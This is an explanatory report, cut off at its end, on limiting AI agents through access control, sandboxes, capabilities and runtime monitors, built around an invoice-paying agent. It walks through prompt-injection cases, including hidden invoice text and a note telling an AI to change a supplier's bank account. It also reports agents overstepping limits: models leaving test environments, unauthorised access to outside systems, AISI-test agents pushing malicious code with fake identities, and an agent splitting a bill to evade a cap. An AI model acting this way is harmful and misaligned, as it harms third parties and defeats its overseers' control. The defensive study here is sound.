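# Limits on AI agents: controlling what they can reach and governing what they do

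## The difference between reaching a resource and acting on it

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that the model can choose and carry out actions through tools such as a web browser, a database or a bank's payment service. Businesses use agents for work with many steps, such as preparing a report or answering a customer's complaint, and the agent takes most of the steps without a person confirming them. Whoever deploys an agent can limit it in two ways. Access control decides which files, networks, accounts and tools the agent can reach. Runtime enforcement examines what the agent is about to do, or has just done, and permits it, changes it or stops it. Engineers worked on both ideas for ordinary computers decades before language models existed. Much of the difficulty with agents is in adapting these older mechanisms to a program whose steps nobody specified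 in advance.

### How an agent works

A language model produces text. To let it act, a developer gives it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. When the model needs a tool, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with particular arguments. In Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, the company writes that "the model never runs anything on its own." A separate program, the harness, does the running. It sends the model the task and the list of tools, reads the tool call that comes back, executes the function, and sends the model the whole conversation again with the result added. The cycle repeats until the model replies without asking for a tool. (For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic's own servers do the executing.)

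*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks for a diagram in a project's README file. The model requests the "shell" tool, supplying a command that prints the file and specifying the folder to run it in. The harness runs the command, adds the file's contents to the conversation and queries the model again. The model can now plan an edit. A single user request may lead to hundreds of these tool calls. At the end, the model writes a short message saying it has finished, but the main output is the changed file on the user's disk.

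*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) stresses that two runs of the same agent on the same task may take different routes. Nobody can therefore approve the sequence of steps beforehand. A developer can instead rely on the ordinary software between the agent's request and its execution, which can block the request.

### Resources, actions and outcomes

A resource is something an agent can be given or denied, such as a file, a network address, an account or a tool. An action is one operation the agent carries out on a resource, with specific arguments. An outcome is the change that an action, or a series of them, causes. When an agent transfers 1,200 from a firm's bank account to pay a debt to a supplier, the account is the resource, the transfer is the action, and the settled debt is the outcome.

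Traditional access control works with resources and broad kinds of operation. *Access Control Fundamentals*, a textbook chapter on operating system security, describes a mechanism that authorises requests from subjects (users, running programs) to perform operations (read, write) on objects (files, network connections). The permissions can be drawn as a grid, with a row for each subject, a column for each object and the permitted operations in the cells. A cell may contain "write", but it does not ordinarily specify what the subject may write or when.

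An outcome can be wrong even when the resource and the payee are both right. Srivastava and Paul (2026) describe a seller in *Agentic Commerce Bench* that has the correct web domain and payment address and delivers the service, but overcharges for it. A check on the seller's identity would approve that payment.

Consider a small firm that uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices as they arrive by email, compares each with the firm's purchase orders, and pays through a bank tool that takes a payee, an amount and a reference. The owner sets five limits:

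- (a) The agent cannot open the payroll files.
- (b) No single payment exceeds 5,000.
- (c) Payments total at most 10,000 a day.
- (d) The agent sends no email outside the firm after reading bank records.
- (e) Each supplier is paid once, for goods received.

Limits of this sort are common in proposals for agents that handle money. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) lists spending caps, approved payees, time limits and amounts above which a person must approve a payment. It also separates questions a program can answer exactly, such as whether an amount is under a cap, from judgements about meaning, which call for looser controls and a person to consult. The owner's five limits differ greatly in what a program must know to apply them, although they look alike.

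### What each limit requires a check to know

Enforcing limit (a), which covers the payroll files, requires knowing only who is asking and for what. The owner gives the agent no password or permission for those files, so it can't open them, whatever the model writes. Capabilities and sandboxes are more refined ways of doing the same thing. Kaptein and colleagues describe access control as a rule that considers the agent's identity and the type of action, but ignores the action's arguments and everything the agent did before. This narrowness makes the rule dependable, but it also means that the information in a protected file may be available elsewhere. If the bank records list salary payments, an agent with access to those records can learn the salaries without opening the payroll files.

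The cap of 5,000 in limit (b) requires a check on each payment, because withholding the bank tool would prevent the agent from paying anybody. The check needs to read only the amount in the tool call, allowing 4,999 and refusing 5,001. A rule like this, which judges a particular action by its arguments, its context or what came before it, is an action policy.

Whether a payment satisfies the daily limit (c) depends on earlier payments. Suppose the agent pays 4,000 at nine o'clock and 4,000 at ten. A third payment of 4,000 at eleven would satisfy the cap on single payments but bring the day's total to 12,000, so the check must refuse a tool call that it would have permitted at nine. An agent's execution path is the sequence of steps it has taken so far in a task. Even this path may be too short a record, since the firm might run the agent several times a day, or run two agents on one account.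 The running total has to be stored outside any single run, so Kaptein and colleagues give their policies access to a shared record covering all of an organisation's agents.

Anyone who keeps a count must also decide what to count. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a language for writing agents' permissions in which the system deducts from an allowance before the tool runs, and a failed call still counts against it. This is prudent for payments, because a bank may have moved the money even though its reply got lost, and an agent that saw only an error message might well try again. The drawback is that a payment that really did fail still reduces the day's allowance of 10,000.

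The email rule in limit (d) covers two steps that are each harmless alone. Kaptein and colleagues use almost the same example, in which reading a database is innocuous but reading it and then emailing an outsider may be a leak. An agent with permission to do both can leak data, and access control could prevent this only by removing one of the permissions. The invoice agent needs both, to confirm that payments have cleared and to ask suppliers about missing order numbers. The check must therefore keep track of whether the agent has read the records. Even then, the rule forbids a harmless query about an order number as well as a copy of the bank statement. Telling them apart would require knowing where the contents of the email came from.

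Limit (e), one payment for goods received, is the hardest. The firm's software can keep a list of paid invoices and refuse to pay one twice, but a supplier may send the same bill under a new number, or the owner may already have paid it by telephone. The agent's history won't show either duplicate. The tool call also doesn't show whether the goods arrived, so a check has to rely on a delivery record and is only as reliable as that record. Shivakumar and colleagues accept the same dependence when their system takes a recipient's address from a designated directory. If an attacker has tampered with the directory, the system will follow its rule correctly and send the message to the wrong place. A clerk can cause the same kind of failure by accidentally ticking the wrong line in the delivery book.

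It is still worth checking whether an agent has already paid for something, because agents do pay twice. Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026), in *Agent Money Benchmark*, gave 12 models 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. When a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, agents paid again in 52 of 108 cases, although every agent could have looked up its own purchases first. Claude Opus 5.5 declined all nine of these requests, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. The researchers' company runs the service through which the models were tested, and each model attempted each task once, so the exact rates deserve less weight than the spread between models.

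### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported on the work of a panel that the US Air Force had set up because it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Guards and locked doors kept outsiders away from the machine, but they couldn't stop a malicious authorized user from writing a program to take data he was not cleared to see. The panel proposed the reference monitor, now an old model in computer security for a trustworthy check. It is a component that compares every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs with a list of what that program may do.

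The panel set three requirements for the monitor. It must always be invoked, because any program that escapes the check becomes part of the security system and needs as much scrutiny as the monitor itself. It must be tamper-proof, or an attacker will change it. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that the other two requirements hold. Anderson applied these requirements to a Honeywell system of the time. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but this protection lapsed whenever the operating system acted on the program's behalf, for instance to read or write data. The operating system itself could be treated as the monitor, but it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to check, and testers had already broken into it several times.

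All three requirements apply to the invoice agent. If the agent also has a browser that is logged in to the bank's website, it can bypass the check on the bank tool and the cap of 5,000. If it can edit the file that stores the figure 5,000, the check is not tamper-proof. The check must also be small enough to test thoroughly, which is possible for a comparison of two numbers but not for a large language model. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a monitor built to this pattern. It is the only route between the model and the tools, runs as a separate process that the agent cannot modify, and applies fixed rules in a fixed order. The claim that it covers every call assumes that the installation has no other route. According to *Kairos* (2026), a monitor placed among the tools covers only the actions that the agent declares, which may not include everything a tool does once it is running.

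Designers usually divide the monitor's work between two components. A policy engine checks a proposed action against the written rules and returns a decision, and an enforcement point intercepts the action and applies that decision. In Agenra, a small core decides whether a call may go ahead, and properties of that core have been proved with the proof checker Lean. Separate Python code passes each call to the core and runs the tool only if the core agrees. This division keeps the part that needs proof small and lets one set of rules serve many tools, but it also means that either component can fail. The proofs do not cover the Python code, which could ignore a correct decision. Kaptein and colleagues make a related distinction between voluntary compliance, where the agent chooses whether to consult the policy engine, and enforced compliance, where every action must pass through it. Both components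 are also limited to the rules the owner has written.

### Why an instruction in the prompt is not enforcement

The easiest way to impose the five limits would be to write them into the prompt, the text that contains the model's instructions. A model given the instruction "never pay more than 5,000" will propose fewer large payments. But Kaptein and colleagues argue that an instruction only changes how likely the model is to propose an action, and that nothing stops the action if the model proposes it anyway.

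*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) measured the difference between reaching a resource and acting on it. Uchibeke replayed 4,371 attacks against 14 models in a simulated bank, with and without a fixed check between the model's request and the transfer. People had written the attacks in a public contest with prize money, trying to talk a payment agent into sending money where it should not. Where the policy allowed some payees and forbade others, the models alone sent money to a forbidden payee in 140 of 76,842 trials, or about one in 550. With the check in place there were none in 69,297, while 25,370 payments still went through. Uchibeke's company makes the check, and a result of zero is close to what the design guarantees, since a program that compares payees with a list will refuse a payee who is not on it. The 140 failures without the check are more informative, because half of them came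 from two of the 790 contest sessions, which suggests that someone who finds a wording that works can keep using it. In other trials, the prompt told the model to call the payment tool although the policy permitted no payments, and the check refused all 9,385 of the resulting calls.

In prompt injection, an attacker who has no direct contact with an agent hides instructions in material it will read, and the model may follow them as if its user had given them. The Record, a security news outlet, describes a CV with invisible text that tells a recruitment system to approve the candidate for interview. Such attacks are possible because models receive instructions and documents as one stream of text. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes an expert at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that a model makes no inherent distinction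 between data and instructions, so the attacks may never be completely preventable. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* compares the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. It advises reducing the risk and the possible damage rather than waiting for a complete fix.

An agent that pays invoices is badly exposed to prompt injection because its job is to read documents from strangers. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that Sublime Security observed in October 2026, in which fake invoices for about $88,000 carried instructions for email-reading agents in tiny white text that a person would not notice. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) report a test in which they sent a bank customer only €0.02, with instructions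 in the transfer description. The bank's AI assistant would read those instructions the next time the customer asked about recent payments.

Suppose a thief uses a forged invoice to persuade the firm's agent to pay 4,800. The payment is within the cap on single payments and, early in the day, the daily cap too. Only the requirement that goods have arrived can block it, and that requirement depends on the delivery book. The two caps still limit the loss to 10,000 a day, however persuasive the thief is.

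The limits also have to hold when nobody is attacking. An agent may misplace a decimal point and try to pay 12,000 for an invoice of 1,200. It may also deliberately do something the owner would forbid, such as splitting a bill of 9,000 into two payments of 4,500 because the cap keeps it from finishing the task. The two payments satisfy both the single-payment cap and the daily total, so the owner would need a further rule that adds up the payments for each invoice. Anderson complained that the computers of 1972 had controls that could contain only accidents, because their designers had never imagined a hostile user. Shivakumar and colleagues, by contrast, aim to block forbidden calls even when the agent proposes them deliberately. Such a check can refuse a payment of 6,000 whatever the reason for it.

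## Restricting which resources an agent can reach

Access control by itself can enforce only one of the owner's five limits, the ban on opening the payroll files. Several mechanisms can enforce that ban, but they behave differently when somebody deceives the agent. Suppose an invoice quotes order 1042, and the agent asks the firm's file server for "orders/1042" to check the invoice against the order. If a forged invoice then gives "payroll/june" as the file containing its order, an agent that copies the name into its next request will ask for the salaries.

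### Permission lists and roles

Most file servers keep an access control list for each file, which names the accounts that may read or change it. When the agent requests "orders/1042", the server finds the agent's account on that file's list and returns the contents. It refuses a request for "payroll/june" if the account isn't on that file's list. The protection therefore depends on which account the agent uses. Ableidinger notes in *Constraining AI agents with Red Hat AI* (2026) that an agent on a laptop typically inherits everything its user can reach, often including the whole network, the files and the credentials in memory. If an owner who can read the payroll file starts the agent from her own account, the server treats the agent's request for that file as hers and grants it.

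A separate account for the agent fixes this. To avoid editing hundreds of lists, administrators usually assign permissions through roles. A role is a named set of permissions, such as "payments clerk", that an administrator defines once and assigns to every person or program doing that job. The set has to cover everything the job may involve, so an agent with the clerk's role has the right to register new payees even while it is only comparing an invoice with an order. Anyone who deceives the agent at that moment can exploit that right.

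The principle of least privilege holds that a program should have only the authority its job needs. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply it to single requests in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*. For a user's request q, they define T(q) as the smallest set of actions that fulfils it and call any action outside T(q) a privilege escalation. If a householder asks an agent to read out messages from her guests, T(q) contains reading the messages. Opening the front door is an escalation, even though the agent has a tool for it. The researchers concede that T(q) is often unknown in advance, so anyone who grants permissions has to guess at it.

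### The confused deputy

A program can have exactly the authority its job needs and still misuse it. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users ran a compiler, a program that translates source code, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on its own use, so the staff let it write files in its home directory, which also held the company's billing file. One user learned the billing file's name and told the compiler to send the debugging output there. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had the right to write to that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

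Hardy couldn't find a faulty line in the compiler. The compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and the staff who installed it, but it couldn't specify which to use for a particular file. Tymshare's engineers tried changing the rules for opening files, adding clauses until the rules contained fourteen logical operators. Clauses that allowed more access created security holes in previously safe programs, and stricter ones broke programs that had worked.

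Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and carries the right to use it. The compiler would get one capability from the staff, for the statistics file, and another from the user, for the debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file couldn't pass one to the compiler, and knowing the file's name wouldn't give him access. Unix has an everyday equivalent, described in University of Texas lecture slides also called *The Confused Deputy*. The program that launches the compiler opens the debugging file using its own limited rights, then passes the open file handle to the compiler, which never deals with a file name.

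The harness could look up order 1042 in the firm's own register and give the agent a capability for that one file. The words "payroll/june" on an invoice would then not give the agent access to anything.

Miller, Yee and Shapiro argue in *Capability Myths Demolished* that permission lists and capabilities are more than two ways of storing the same facts. Both can be read from a grid of users and files, where a list is a column and one program's set of capabilities is a row, but they work differently when a program requests a file. In a list-based system, the program names a file, and the system then checks whether the program has the right to it. The name can come from anybody, including an attacker. A capability both names the file and gives the right to it. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that the two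 systems are fundamentally different.

Capabilities help a language model less than they helped Hardy's compiler. A programmer had already decided which output went to which file, so capabilities only had to let the compiler express that decision. A language model makes a new decision at every step, based on text that may include text an attacker wrote. If the invoice agent has capabilities for the orders and for the bank, a forged invoice can't give it access to the payroll, but it may still persuade the agent to use the bank.

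### Credentials with a scope and an expiry time

A capability in Hardy's sense needs an operating system to guard it, so services on different computers rely on credentials such as passwords, keys and tokens. To fetch the order, the harness might ask the firm's login service for a token that identifies the agent, permits it to read orders and expires in ten minutes. The file server checks the token's signature, scope and expiry time, then returns "orders/1042". It refuses "payroll/june", which is outside the token's scope. Expiry limits how long a thief can use a stolen token, but it doesn't protect against a forged invoice that the agent reads while the token is still valid.

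The scope of an agent's access matters more when the agent itself is deceived. Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, describes an agent that was reading public comments on a GitHub project. One comment contained an instruction to copy data from private projects into a public one, and the agent followed it. It could do so because its token gave it access to every project the user had.

A token is also a piece of text, and anyone who has a copy can usually use it. If an agent can read its own token, an attacker can trick it into emailing the token to someone. *CapSeal* (2026) describes a system in which the agent never receives the credential in readable form. Instead, the agent asks a separate component to carry out an operation, and that component supplies the credential. This keeps the credential safe, but an attacker can still try to trick the agent into requesting the wrong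 operation.

### File and network sandboxes

A sandbox confines a running program to a limited environment. The owner can start the agent in one that contains only the folders for orders and invoices. The request for "payroll/june" then fails whatever account the agent uses, because the file doesn't exist there. She can also send the agent's network traffic through a proxy, an intermediary that allows connections only to listed addresses, such as those of the bank and the firm's mail server. If the agent learns the salaries elsewhere, it can't post them on a stranger's website, but it can still email them, because the mail server is on the list and will forward a message to anyone.

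Developers often build sandboxes from containers, which share the host machine's kernel, the part of the operating system that controls memory and devices. Virtual machines use more computing resources, but each has its own kernel. Alhindi objects that both put a single boundary around the agent and all its tools, so an address opened for one tool is open to the rest. The boundary can also fail, as it did in July 2026, when models OpenAI was testing left their test environment, as Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

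A setup error can leave a sandbox open even when its software has no flaw. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models online. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed those containing the fourth case. Trying to open an outside connection from inside the sandbox before each test would probably have exposed the mistake.

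### The AISI incident

A boundary may also work as its operators intend and still allow harm. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was testing agents with a hacking challenge on a simulated network. It had given them internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in 10 of 122 runs agents took a total of 19 actions that were beyond the scope of the test and directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

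In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and used several fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it judged that several cases had come close and that avoiding harm had depended on people's vigilance. No agent had broken out of its sandbox or attacked AISI's own systems. Staff learned of the activity when general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic leaving a test machine. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine affected runs out of the 43 that used Mythos 5.

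The agents had much wider internet access than they needed for its stated purpose of downloading tools, which only requires fetching files from websites. Proposing code to a stranger's project or sending somebody a message requires writing to a website. A proxy that only let agents fetch files from chosen sites would have allowed the downloads and blocked most of what the agents attempted. A list of permitted sites alone might not have been enough, because GitHub hosts both the tools that agents need and the projects they could attack. AISI paused its riskiest tests after the incident. By October it had tightened internet access and added monitoring during the tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

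The model's own judgement would have been a poor substitute for narrower access. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated replications of the test. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. It also often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment must prevent harm however the models behave.

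### Passing narrower rights to a sub-agent

Agents increasingly hand parts of a job to other agents. Suppose the invoice agent asks a sub-agent to read an attachment. The sub-agent needs access to that attachment and nothing else, but permission lists make such narrow access awkward to grant. As Miller and colleagues explain, list-based systems generally identify programs by user account, and usually only an administrator can create an account. So in practice, a sub-agent is likely to run under its parent's account with all its parent's rights.

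With capabilities, the parent can pass on a reference to the single attachment only if it already has that reference and a channel to the sub-agent. This means no transfer can connect two programs that previously had no path between them. The owner can therefore trace the existing connections to work out how far a right could ever spread.

The parent cannot take back a capability once it has passed it on. To be able to revoke access later, it can instead pass on a forwarder, a small program that relays requests to the attachment. When the job is finished, the parent disables the forwarder. The sub-agent keeps its reference, but the reference no longer works for the sub-agent or for anyone the sub-agent gave it to.

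Tokens can work in a similar way. *CapSeal* points to macaroons, a form of token to which any holder can add restrictions without asking the issuer. The issuer has a secret key k and a function H that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. It signs a token called id with

s₀ = H(k, id)

To restrict the token to one attachment, the parent adds the restriction c₁ and replaces the signature with

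s₁ = H(s₀, c₁)

The sub-agent receives s₁ and the text of the restriction. It can add further restrictions in the same way, but it cannot remove c₁, because that would require s₀. The issuer knows k, so it can recompute the chain and check that every restriction holds.

These schemes rely on the parent to narrow the rights it passes on, and a deceived parent may pass on everything it has. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) identifies this risk as the main difference from older systems, which trusted a program to protect its own credentials and narrow them when delegating. With a language model, ordinary software has to limit which rights the parent can pass on. For example, the harness could refuse to start an attachment reader with any right beyond opening attachments, whatever the parent requests.

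Narrow rights are also of limited value if the sub-agent can ask a more powerful agent to act for it. Ji and colleagues compare this with a known weakness in Android phones, where an app without location permission obtained the phone's location through the settings app. Similarly, an attachment reader with no access to the bank can tell its parent that the invoice is approved and urgent. If the parent pays, it has misused its own authority at another's request, as Hardy's compiler did. Ji and colleagues' system, SEAgent, attaches fixed labels to agents, tools and databases, and applies rules on which sequences of calls and messages between them are allowed. It can block a call, permit it or ask the user.

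SEAgent's designers report that it stopped every attack in their benchmarks. But the design assumes that agents exceed their task only when hostile input prompts them to, and the agents in AISI's tests did so with no attacker involved.

### An experiment with a verified kernel

Every mechanism described so far depends on the software that enforces it. Anderson's panel wanted that software to be small enough to check completely. Alhindi's study uses seL4, a kernel of about 10,000 lines of code in which every access requires a capability. Machine-checked proofs show that the kernel's code matches its specification and that a program can change only what its capabilities allow. The proofs apply to particular configurations and assume that the hardware works correctly.

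Alhindi's running example is an accounts-payable team of five agents that together do work much like the invoice agent's. Each agent and each tool runs in its own protection domain, a separate area of memory with its own set of capabilities. An agent starts with no capabilities, so it can use a tool only through a channel that the designer has granted. The email agent has a channel only to the inbox, and if instructions in an email lead it to attempt a payment, the kernel refuses the call. The bank's functions have separate channels, so one agent can approve a payment but only another can make it. The kernel also attaches a number to each call to identify the caller, and a hijacked agent cannot change this number to impersonate another agent.

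Alhindi measured the effect on prompt injection with AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent a task in a simulated world and plants an attacker's instruction in the data the agent's tools return. The banking and workplace-chat suites contain 249 cases with an attack and 37 tasks without one. Alhindi ran each three times using gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Only the agent ran inside seL4. AgentDojo's tools stayed on the host computer behind a single proxy domain with one channel per function, so the experiment tested the kernel's refusals but not the isolation of one tool from another.

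In one version, the agent had a channel for every function, and in the other, it had channels only for the functions its task needed. The model received the same prompt and list of functions in both.

| | Every function granted | Only the task's functions granted |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 358 of 747 (48%) | 52 of 747 (7%) |
| Attacks that succeeded with the attacker in full control of the agent | 248 of 249 | 67 of 248 (27%) |
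| Tasks done without an attack | 68% | 58% |
| Tasks done under attack | 46% | 43% |

The limits caused most of the fall in successful attacks. Moving the agent into seL4 made little difference by itself, since attacks succeeded in 52% of trials when AgentDojo ran normally. With the narrower grant, the model attempted 2,095 calls to functions it did not have, and the kernel refused them all.

The 7% figure still makes the kernel look slightly more effective than it is. For the row with the attacker in full control, Alhindi replaced the model with a script that made every call the attack required. The kernel stopped 181 of 248 attacks, or 73%, and the other 67 succeeded. Far fewer attacks succeeded with the real model, partly because gpt-4o-mini often ignored the planted instruction or failed to carry it out. An owner worried about a malicious plug-in should expect an attack success rate nearer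 to 27% than to 7%.

Every attack that got through used only functions that the user's task needed. About half of those that succeeded against the model used send_money, which the agent had because the user wanted to pay a bill, to send money to the attacker. The agent's capability for send_money covers any recipient, so refusing the payment requires a further rule. That rule can restrict the recipient, as in Progent, which checks the arguments of each call, or where the recipient's details came from, as in CaMeL and FIDES.

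Alhindi describes the drop in completed tasks as not significant, but the evidence for that is thin. Without an attack, the share of tasks completed fell by ten percentage points, with a p-value of 0.267. If the limits had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in four. But with only 37 tasks, a test would usually miss a real loss of ten points. The smaller fall under attack, from 46% to 43%, is more reassuring because it is based on 249 cases. Some of the failures may be easy to avoid by hiding the functions that the model was not allowed to use but sometimes tried to use anyway.

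Alhindi acknowledges that the grants were a best case. They came from AgentDojo's reference solutions, which list the functions that solve each task. That is close to knowing Ji and colleagues' T(q) in advance. An owner who sets up the invoice agent in January doesn't know what she will ask of it in June, so she will grant more, and more attacks will get through. The kernel's proofs also don't cover the prototype, because it is a debug build running on an emulated processor.

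### What a team can reach together

Dividing the work among several agents narrows what each can do, but text still passes between them. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a rule of thumb for a single agent. Until somebody finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session:

- It can process untrustworthy input.
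- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision, such as a person's approval. The invoice agent has all three, since it reads strangers' emails, sees bank records and makes payments. The owner could comply by approving each payment herself, although Meta warns that people sometimes confirm a request without looking at it.

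In Alhindi's team each agent obeys the rule when considered alone. The email agent reads untrusted text but sees no private data and can't pay. The payment agent sees the bank balance and can pay but never reads an email. To judge the team as a whole, Alhindi labels the functions by what they do: U for bringing in untrusted text, P for revealing private data, and C for making a change or sending something outside. F(a) is the set of functions that agent a can call. Two agents are connected if one can pass text to the other, either directly or through a tool that one writes to and the other reads. R(U) is the set of agents that untrusted text can reach along these connections, and R(P) is the set that private data can reach. The team breaks the rule if

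∃ a ∈ R(U) ∩ R(P) such that F(a) carries C

The condition is that both untrusted text and private data can reach some agent that can act. A program can check this in advance, because the connections come from the same files that set what the kernel allows.

The check shows that four of the five agents on the accounts-payable team break the rule. Text from an email goes from the email agent to the invoice agent and then to the coordinator, which can change suppliers' bank details. The invoice agent also writes notes in a shared ledger that the approval and payment agents read. Only the email agent follows the rule, because it can't change anything.

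The remedy was to replace the email agent with a small program that contains no language model. It extracts the invoice number, order number, total and supplier from each email and discards the rest. Alhindi then sent both versions of the team a genuine invoice with a note asking any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. In the original team, the note reached the coordinator in 23 of 40 runs, and the coordinator changed the account in seven of those. In one run it also replaced the accounts of two other suppliers. No money went to the attacker during the test, because the team had approved each invoice with the old account details, but the next payment would have gone to the new account. In the revised team, the note reached no agent and no account changed in 40 runs. That result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7%, so the stronger evidence is that the revised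 design leaves the note no route to an agent.

That argument depends on the extraction program's four fields being harmless. A supplier field that accepted whole sentences could let an instruction through. Alhindi's P label also covers only private data, whereas Meta's rule counts access to sensitive systems too. In a team with no private data, an agent that read emails and made payments would pass Alhindi's check, even though a forged invoice could steer its payments. Some jobs, such as answering a supplier's complaint, need the full text of an email. The owner would then have to remove either private data or the power to act from every agent that the text can reach.

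The method also works only if the team's members and connections are fixed from the start. If agents create sub-agents as they work, there is no complete map to check beforehand, and the analysis would have to track rights as they are granted and withdrawn.

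## Which rules about behaviour can be enforced while an agent runs

The invoice agent needs the bank tool and an email account, and it can misuse both however narrowly the owner grants access. Her other four limits concern what the agent does with them, so enforcing those limits requires checking its actions as it runs. Some rules cannot be enforced this way, however well engineers build the check. The theory of which rules can be enforced was first developed for ordinary programs, and it applies to agents with few changes.

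### Safety and liveness

A trace is the sequence of actions a program carries out in one run. It can be infinite, because some programs, such as an agent that pays invoices as they arrive, have no planned end. A prefix of a trace is the part from its beginning up to some step.

A safety property is a rule whose violations always show in a finite prefix and can't be repaired afterwards. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), give a formal definition. If P(σ) means that the trace σ obeys the rule, then P is a safety property when

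P(σ) is false ⇒ σ has a finite prefix σ′ such that P(τ) is false for every trace τ that begins with σ′

The cap of 5,000 is a safety property. A payment of 6,000 violates it at that step, and a refund the next day doesn't undo the violation.

A liveness property requires something to happen eventually. Formally, every finite trace can be extended into one that obeys the rule. An example is "the agent eventually pays every approved invoice". However long an invoice has been waiting, the agent could still pay it, so no finite trace proves a violation.

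Any rule that judges traces one at a time can be split into a safety part and a liveness part. This split is useful for the owner's limit (e), "Each supplier is paid once, for goods received". The ban on paying an invoice twice is a safety property, and the requirement that suppliers be paid at all is a liveness property. The condition about goods is also a safety property, provided that the trace includes the entries in the delivery book.

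### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a program

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considered monitors that watch a program's steps and terminate the program when its next step would violate a rule. Firewalls and reference monitors of the kind Anderson's panel proposed are examples. Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties.

The proof relies on three limits on the monitor. The monitor observes only one run, so the rule must judge each trace without comparing it to others. It has no access to future steps, so it can't allow a forbidden prefix even if later steps might make the trace acceptable, because the program might stop there. If it rejects a trace, it must do so after a finite number of steps. Any rule that meets these three conditions is a safety property.

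In one of Schneider's examples, a customer has paid for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except deliver it, but can't make the seller deliver, because the seller can simply do nothing. Similarly, a monitor can keep the invoice agent from spending money on the wrong things, but it can't make the agent pay a bill.

A monitor that refuses every action would satisfy any safety property that permits doing nothing, so the theory also needs a way to rule out useless monitors. Ligatti and colleagues require a monitor to be sound, meaning that everything it lets through obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it doesn't interfere with a program that already obeys the rule. A monitor that refuses all payments is sound for the cap of 5,000 but not transparent.

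*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) adapts the result to agents that call tools. Ray's monitor has a limited kind of memory and decides on each call before it takes effect. It can enforce exactly those safety properties for which its memory is enough to tell a permitted prefix from a forbidden one. For the daily limit (c), a running total is enough, but the date has to come from a trusted clock. Otherwise, an agent could get a fresh allowance by giving tomorrow's date. A separate cap for each supplier would require a running total for each one.

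Applying such rules takes little computation, but analysing them beforehand can be impossible. An owner might want to know whether a set of rules can ever refuse anything, since a mistake could leave it with no effect. Ray proves that no program can answer this for every set of rules if the rules may use two counters that can rise and fall and can test whether a counter is at zero. If counters only rise, and the rules compare them only with fixed numbers, a program can always find the answer. Ordinary daily caps are in this easier class, but a pair of caps may not be if refunds can lower their counts.

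Schneider's monitor terminates the program, whereas an agent's harness usually refuses the call and lets the model try something else. Schneider shows that allowing the program to continue after a refusal doesn't enlarge the set of enforceable rules, but it may change what the agent does next. Ray ran an agent on the same 389 test tasks with and without a monitor that used a small language model to judge each call. The monitor prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but five others succeeded only when it was present. A more permissive monitor prevented 29 attacks, while 22 others succeeded only when it was present. Ray takes the new successes as proof that refusals alter later behaviour. If the agent's runs vary anyway, some of these successes would occur by chance, and chance could explain the whole difference for the permissive monitor.

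### An automaton for the email rule

Schneider represents rules as automata. An automaton specifies, for each of its states, which actions the program may take and which state comes next. Limit (d), which bans email to outsiders after the agent has read bank records, needs two states and is almost the same as his first example, a ban on sending messages after reading a file.

| Current state | Agent reads bank records | Agent emails an outsider | Agent does anything else |
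|---|---|---|---|
| Not read | Allow, change to "Read" | Allow | Allow |
| Read | Allow | Refuse | Allow |

The automaton starts in "Not read". Suppose the agent needs to get an order number missing from an invoice and check whether an earlier payment has cleared. It might do these tasks in either order.

| Step | First trace | State afterwards | Second trace | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
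| 1 | Opens the invoice | Not read | Opens the invoice | Not read |
| 2 | Emails the supplier for the order number | Not read | Reads the bank records | Read |
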